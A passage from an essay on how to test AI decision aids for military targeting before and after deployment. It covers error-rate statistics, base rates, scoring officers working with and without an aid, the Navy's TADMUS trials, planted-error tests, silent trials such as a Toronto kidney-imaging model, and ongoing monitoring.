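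Medical researchers recommend something similar. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 paper on heart drugs, lists six stages: tests on past data, tests on data from other places and periods, a silent trial, a small study with clinicians, a randomised trial and continued monitoring. However, the later stages are often skipped. According to *Transforming sepsis management*, fewer than 10 per cent of the AI medical devices approved by the US regulator are supported by prospective clinical trials, which follow new patients instead of using old records.

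### A claim that can fail

A hypothetical aid reads satellite images and intelligence records and marks each building around an enemy port as military or civilian. An officer confirms or rejects each mark. If the developer says only that the aid is highly accurate, no test can contradict the claim. The developer could make it testable by stating that intelligence officers with two weeks' training, reviewing 40 buildings a shift from records as old as those in the current database, will classify fewer than 1 in 100 civilian buildings as military and miss fewer than 1 in 5 military ones.

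The claim needs a separate limit for each of the two mistakes because they do different kinds of harm. The commander should choose both limits before the test, since afterwards it will be tempting to accept whatever the aid achieved. The error rate of officers working without the aid is a useful guide. A limit of 1 civilian building wrongly passed in 100 would be an improvement if those officers wrongly pass 3 in 100, but it would allow five times as many mistakes if they wrongly pass only 1 in 500.

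The testers then need to know what each building was, from evidence that neither the aid nor the officers will see. They could use buildings at home, which inspectors can visit, or buildings from an earlier campaign that troops later searched. Home buildings are easier to check but may look nothing like those around the enemy port, so a mixture is probably best. Whoever establishes the answers shouldn't know what the aid said about the building, because its answer can easily sway them in doubtful cases.

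Some test questions have no agreed answer. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes this problem for ships near a coast. Crews generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat, but many aircraft fly in between, and a pilot who ignores radio warnings may be attacking, harassing the ship or flying without a working radio. Testers can score separately whether the crew identified the aircraft correctly and whether they responded well given the information they had. The author of a simulated scenario knows what the aircraft was. The right response is a matter of judgement, so testers can ask several experts who haven't seen the crew's decision what the crew should have done. If the experts split evenly, the testers should report the case separately instead of treating one side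 as correct.

### The number and mix of cases

Suppose the aid judges all ten buildings in a test correctly. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 26 per cent. So at 95 per cent confidence, the ten successes rule out only error rates above 26 per cent. The DCGS-A test used ten planted stories, so its results were just as uncertain.

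To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent, the testers need 299 cases without an error, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 5 per cent. Dividing three by the number of error-free cases gives roughly the same upper limit on the error rate. If the aid makes one error, the testers need about 475 cases in all to support the same claim.

These figures assume independent trials. Three hundred images of the same ten buildings are closer to ten trials than to 300, because whatever causes the aid to make an error on a building in one image will probably cause the same error in the others. Three hundred decisions by one officer aren't independent either, since that officer may be unusually careful. It is better to spread the cases over many buildings and officers, and to widen the stated margin of error where that isn't possible.

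The mix of cases in a test matters as much as their number. If the port area has 1,000 buildings, of which 50 (5 per cent) are military, and the aid correctly classifies 90 per cent of both the military and the civilian buildings, it will mark 45 military buildings and 95 civilian ones as military. Only 45 of its 140 alerts, or 32 per cent, will be correct.

Suppose the developer tests the same aid on 500 military and 500 civilian buildings, which is a natural way to assemble a test set. The aid correctly marks 450 military buildings and wrongly marks 50 civilian ones, so 90 per cent of its alerts are correct. The software is the same, but an officer who expects nine in ten alerts to be correct at the port will be badly misled. For 90 per cent of the alerts there to be correct, the aid would have to classify about 99.5 per cent of the civilian buildings correctly.

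The 90 per cent that Israeli officers reported for Lavender described people the system had already selected, so it is comparable to the 32 per cent of the aid's alerts that are correct, not to the aid's 90 per cent accuracy. Testers can save effort by using a balanced collection, as long as they report the error rate for each kind of building separately. Readers can then calculate the share of alerts that would be correct in a place where real targets are rarer.

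### Scoring people, the aid and the two together

Suppose an aid is right 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and its users accept 95 per cent of its right advice and catch 20 per cent of its wrong advice. In 1,000 cases, the users accept 855 of the aid's 900 right answers and correct 20 of its 100 wrong ones. The team is right in 875 cases, or 87.5 per cent, which is less often than the aid alone.

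If the same officers are right 80 per cent of the time without the aid, readers need all three scores to understand the result. A report that compares only assisted and unassisted officers will correctly show that the aid helps, but not that the officers' review makes the aid's answers worse overall. A report that gives only the aid's own 90 per cent will overstate what the force gets. To match the aid while still rejecting 5 per cent of its good advice, the officers would have to catch 45 per cent of its errors.

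The drop in accuracy isn't enough to justify removing the officers. The two errors they corrected might be civilian buildings that the aid had marked as military, and the four or five correct answers they overturned might be military buildings that they left alone. In that case the review lowered the team's accuracy but prevented attacks on two civilian buildings. Whether that result is better depends on what the military buildings contained, so the commander needs the counts for each kind of error as well as the overall percentage.

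Testers can compare the team with the aid using fewer cases if they score both on the same ones, which is possible because the team has to see the aid's answer to every case anyway. In this example, about 800 cases would give them a good chance of detecting the difference between 87.5 and 90 per cent, because they need to look only at the cases where the officers overruled the aid. If the team and the aid answered different sets of cases, the testers would need about 2,500 for each.

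Comparing officers' judgements with and without the aid takes more care, because an officer who has seen a building once will remember it. The testers can divide the buildings into two sets. Half the officers judge the first set with the aid and the second without it, and the other half do the reverse, so that an easier set or a more talented group doesn't bias the comparison. The US Navy used this kind of design in the 1990s.

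### The Navy's trials after the Vincennes

The Navy's programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), began after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988. It was also a response to the attack on the frigate Stark, whose captain had taken the approaching aircraft to be harmless. A display that merely made crews readier to fire, or slower to fire, would have prevented one disaster and made the other more likely.

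Early simulator tests reproduced some of the confusion aboard the Vincennes. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report that experienced officers mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first opinion of a contact after new information had contradicted it. To help with these problems, the researchers designed a display that drew each aircraft's past height and distance, showed with an arrow whether it was climbing, and listed the evidence for and against treating it as a threat. The list included assumptions, for instance that the aircraft was carrying a weapon. They left as much of the decision as possible to the officers.

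Eight expert crews then worked through four peacekeeping scenarios in a simulated control room. In each scenario, many ambiguous aircraft appeared in a short time. Each crew used the new display alongside its usual equipment in two scenarios and the usual equipment alone in the other two, and the researchers varied the order. At set moments, the researchers asked each crew's captain and tactical action officer which contacts mattered most, and compared their answers with those of five independent experts.

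With the display, the crews identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through the scenarios. Late in the scenarios they did about equally well with and without it, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious. They were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats when they had the display. They rated its usefulness at an average of 5.97 out of 7, and observers who checked once a minute found them looking at it in 66 per cent of checks.

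This is far better evidence than a demonstration. The users were experienced, the comparison was fair, and the main measures didn't depend on whether the crews liked the display. But it doesn't cover the mistake that prompted the programme, which was firing on a harmless aircraft. A crew that fired at every approaching aircraft would also defend itself promptly against real threats. To show that the display would help prevent another Vincennes, the researchers needed to count the harmless aircraft that crews fired on, both with the display and without it. Morrison and colleagues report that officers rated part of the display highly for avoiding such mistakes, but they give no count.

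The researchers had also predicted that better-informed crews would hold back longer from provocative acts such as warning an aircraft or pointing a fire-control radar at it. The number of these acts didn't change. Several experts then argued that the measure might be a poor one, because a commander can reasonably decide against provoking an aircraft near a coast. The experts may be right, but the researchers should have settled that question before the trial. If they drop a measure only when they dislike the result, it can't provide evidence against the display.

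Crews using the display also talked less, which the researchers took as a benefit because the officers no longer had to ask one another for basic data. But Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, describes NASA experiments in which airline-style crews used either paper checklists or electronic ones with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists tended to follow them anyway and discussed their decisions less. Less talk could mean that a crew has the information it needs or that nobody is questioning the screen. The Navy could have found out which by putting false data on the display in some scenarios, but the published account mentions no such test.

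The programme's last experiment was larger. It compared eight six-person teams that received the display and extra training with eight that received neither (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002, *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision*). The 96 officers averaged nearly ten years' service. Two raters judged each team's actions from transcripts without knowing which group it belonged to, and agreed 97 per cent of the time on average. Johnston, Paris and Smith called such agreement a major challenge in their 1999 plan for the experiment, *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*. To achieve it, they rewrote the scoring form, trained the raters and gave them a notebook of criteria.

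The teams with the display and training communicated better and showed more initiative. The main result, however, is each officer's efficiency score, which is the team's performance minus that officer's reported workload, with both on a common scale. The score can therefore rise just because officers find the work easier. It improved most for the two officers who used the display. Everyone in a team received the same performance mark, so the extra improvement for those two must have come from lower reported workload. Reducing workload is worthwhile in a ship's control room, but it isn't evidence of fewer wrong decisions.

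When the researchers divided the score by timing, teams with the display and training did better mainly on actions that were correct but late, and hardly differed from the others on actions taken on time. The researchers suggest that these teams were being more deliberate. That could help a crew with several minutes to decide, but would have done little for the Patriot crew that had one minute to judge the Tornado.

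The design also can't separate the effect of the display from that of the training, and the researchers could not assign officers to the two groups at random. Five teams had tried the display without the training in 1998, as a rehearsal. A full third group using only the display would have shown which of the two was worth paying for. A more recent experiment keeps the comparison with and without an aid but also relies on a combined score. *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Tradeoffs in Human-Autonomy Teams* describes 28 military personnel who flew or fought ten simulated missions, alternating between missions with and without an aid, and were more efficient with it. A buyer should ask for the performance figures separately.

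### Planting errors for users to find

Baggage screeners hardly ever see a bomb, so one who has stopped paying attention may go unnoticed for years. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many airports test for this by projecting stored X-ray images of weapons onto the images of real bags. Many countries require these tests, which identify officers who miss too many threats. However, some of the projected images look unrealistic, and a screener might learn to spot the fakes without getting better at spotting bombs.

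Military testers can avoid planting obvious fakes by using real mistakes. For example, they could restore the old database entry for a barracks that has become a clinic, and leave the recent imagery where an officer could find it. Suppose they plant 50 such records for officers working without the aid and 50 for officers with it. If the first group catches 30 and the second only 15, the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The aid has made the officers less careful, even if all its calculations were correct. A trial like this before February 2026 could have shown whether Maven's users were relying on the software to find outdated records.

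The planted records must be rare. People who find a mistake in every second case start to suspect all of them, as the Australian trainees did with their labels, and the trial will then overstate how well users catch mistakes. If 2 per cent of the records are false, each group needs 2,500 records to include 50 false ones. At 12 minutes a record, the 5,000 records for the two groups take 1,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 25 officers. That is a lot of staff time, but it is reasonable for a system with tens of thousands of users.

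Testers should plant different kinds of fault, because users who catch one kind may miss another. They can have the aid give a wrong recommendation, leave out an alert, or repeat a claim from three sources that all copied the same report. They should also vary the conditions. Hay wants the Army to run such experiments at its combat training centres, comparing rested units with units short of sleep, and comparing the same recommendations shown as confidence scores, ranked lists or coloured symbols. He argues that ordinary academic studies can't reproduce the fatigue and danger of combat. Training centres can't reproduce the danger either, but they can produce fatigue by keeping people awake for two days.

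Planting errors in live military work is much riskier than planting them at an airport. A screener who stops a bag because of a false image delays a passenger by a minute, but a false target that an officer fails to catch could reach a missile crew. Testers should therefore plant most errors in exercises. When they use the live queue, the software should withdraw the planted case as soon as the officer decides and before anyone else can act on it.

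### Running the aid beside live work

In a silent trial, the aid receives live data and stores its recommendations, but the people doing the work can't see them. An example from a children's hospital in Toronto shows why this is worth doing. Researchers there had built a program that used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. On images held back from the original set, the program scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means it always ranks an obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one and 0.5 is no better than chance.

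The researchers then ran the model silently on new patients from August to December 2020. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that its score fell to 0.50. The model classed all 523 kidneys as obstructed, including the 387 that were not. The doctors never saw these predictions, so no child had an unnecessary operation because of them.

The researchers suspected that the new patients were younger and had obstructions on a different side more often, but adjusting the program for age and side barely helped. The problem was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to 0.85. They retrained the program on both collections and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, in which it scored about 0.91. Even then, the program wrongly flagged nearly half the clear kidneys,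 because the researchers had set it to miss as few obstructions as possible.

An expert reading the program's design probably wouldn't have predicted this failure, and the first test couldn't reveal it because all the test images came from the same collection. A military aid receives data from many more sources than a hospital program does. A new drone camera, a different map projection or an allied database with another date format could cause the same kind of failure.

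Hospitals have a great advantage in testing predictions because they can later observe the outcome. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes another silent trial, in which a program predicted how long children would stay in hospital and its forecasts for 1,052 admissions were hidden from the staff for six months. When each child went home, the testers had the reference answer. Some military predictions can be checked the same way. If the aid forecasts which enemy ships will leave port by Friday, the testers can count the ships on Friday. But if it identifies a building as a barracks, they can't check the answer so quickly.

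To check identifications, the testers will have to investigate a sample. Suppose that in a month the staff judge 2,000 buildings and the hidden aid agrees with them on 1,900. The testers should investigate all 100 disagreements to see whether the staff or the aid was right more often. They should also investigate perhaps 100 of the agreements, picked at random, because the aid and the staff can both rely on the same outdated record, and might well have agreed at Minab for that reason.

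A silent trial can't show how people will use the advice, so it can't replace the tests with planted errors, only add to them. There is also no standard method to copy. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, reports that researchers use different terms for silent trials and that healthcare has no formal guidance on how to run them. An army would need to write down in advance how long the trial will last, which version it covers and what result would stop it.

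### Limits, logs and retests

An aid that passes these trials is ready for the kind of work it was tested on. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their staff may use such software, and that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination first. The aid at the port might at first be limited to fixed sites, with no building within 200 metres of a known school or clinic, and no more than 40 buildings per officer per shift. The commander could relax a limit once the results justified it, but results from a trial of 40 buildings a shift would not yet justify 80.

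The logs need to include the software version, the recommendation, the evidence the officer opened, the time taken and the final decision. Even before anyone knows the outcomes, a very low override rate can be a sign that officers are rushing their approvals, as it might be in any logs for Lavender. If overrides suddenly rise, either officers trust the aid less or it has got worse, and someone should find out which.

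Checking outcomes takes more effort. Each month, a small team could pick 100 past recommendations at random, both accepted and rejected, and use later imagery, captured documents or people on the ground to find out what was there. Random selection is important because less visible mistakes don't prompt inquiries the way disasters do. Some cases will remain unknown, and the team should report how many. If 30 of the 100 are unknown and 2 of the other 70 were errors, the error rate in that sample could be anywhere from 2 to 32 per cent.

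Any change in the model, the data or the task can make earlier results out of date. The Toronto program failed after a change in file format, though nobody had changed the model. The tested TADMUS display also differed from the one Morrison and colleagues describe as current. They had dropped a part that officers disliked and added a map, and were testing the new version as they wrote. For software that changes every few weeks, testers can keep a secret set of cases and run each version through it overnight. They will need to replace some of the cases regularly, because a developer who receives a score after each attempt can gradually fit the software to the test.

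Testers don't need to repeat every trial for every update. If the new version makes the same kinds of mistake at about the same rate and looks the same on the screen, a small check with users is probably enough. If it makes a new kind of mistake, testers need to run a new planted-error trial. CSET also wants units to renew their certification regularly, which would catch changes in the staff, because a headquarters that passed two years ago may have no one left who took part.

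### War, rare events and adaptive enemies

Testing usually doesn't hold up a force at war, though officials object that such a force can't wait. A silent trial runs while the staff continue with their existing method, and ten officers can assess 300 buildings in six hours if each building takes one officer 12 minutes. The whole sequence of tests would take months, but armies have that long before most wars. The Pentagon, for example, had been using Maven's algorithms for more than eight years when the war with Iran began.

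In a real emergency, a short test is still worth running because it takes far fewer cases to show that an aid is bad than to show that it is good. An aid that is wrong 20 per cent of the time has about a 1 in 800 chance of getting through 30 independent cases without an error, so an afternoon of testing would almost certainly expose it. The same afternoon could not distinguish an aid that is wrong 1 per cent of the time from one that is wrong 3 per cent of the time, so the commander would have to keep the initial limits tight and continue counting errors. Even an afternoon may be too long if missiles are already falling and the existing tool has failed. Using an untested aid is justified in that emergency, but having used it is no reason to describe it as proven afterwards.

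Rare events are harder to test. Testers can plant them in a trial to make them common, then use their real frequency to estimate how often errors will occur in service. This works for known problems such as outdated records and broken IFF equipment. It can't cover failures that nobody has thought of, although silent trials on large amounts of live data will find some of them. Some error rates are also too low to verify in practice, since showing that an aid makes a fatal mistake less than once in 10,000 cases would take about 30,000 error-free trials. When the tolerable rate is that low, the force needs a separate safeguard, such as a check of new imagery by someone who hasn't seen the aid's answer, and it should test the safeguard too.

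When an enemy adapts, an aid's error rate depends partly on what that enemy has learned. The simulated aircraft in the last TADMUS experiment didn't react to the crews. A better trial would give an opposing team a copy of the aid and two weeks to study it. If the aid misjudges 4 per cent of ordinary buildings but 30 per cent of those the team has disguised, the commander knows how much deception can raise its error rate. The results will become outdated as real enemies learn, so the testers will need to repeat the trial, but users of an untested aid have even less idea of what to expect.

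### Questions that no trial can answer

Some uncertainty will remain no matter how many cases the testers run. CSET calls uncertainty about what an enemy will do irreducible, because the enemy may not have decided yet. Even if an aid's past forecasts scored well, the next war may start with a decision unlike any in the sample. In an honest report, the testers would state which conditions they tried and leave the others blank, even if those include the war the commander most expects.

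Testers cannot decide how many mistakes are tolerable, because that is a moral, legal and political question. They can report that an aid would reduce wrongly approved civilian buildings from 3 in 100 to 1 in 100, but whether that is acceptable also depends on how the force uses the aid. A force that reviews 1,000 civilian buildings a month by the old method wrongly approves 30. If the aid lets it review 5,000, it wrongly approves 50, although each decision is more reliable.
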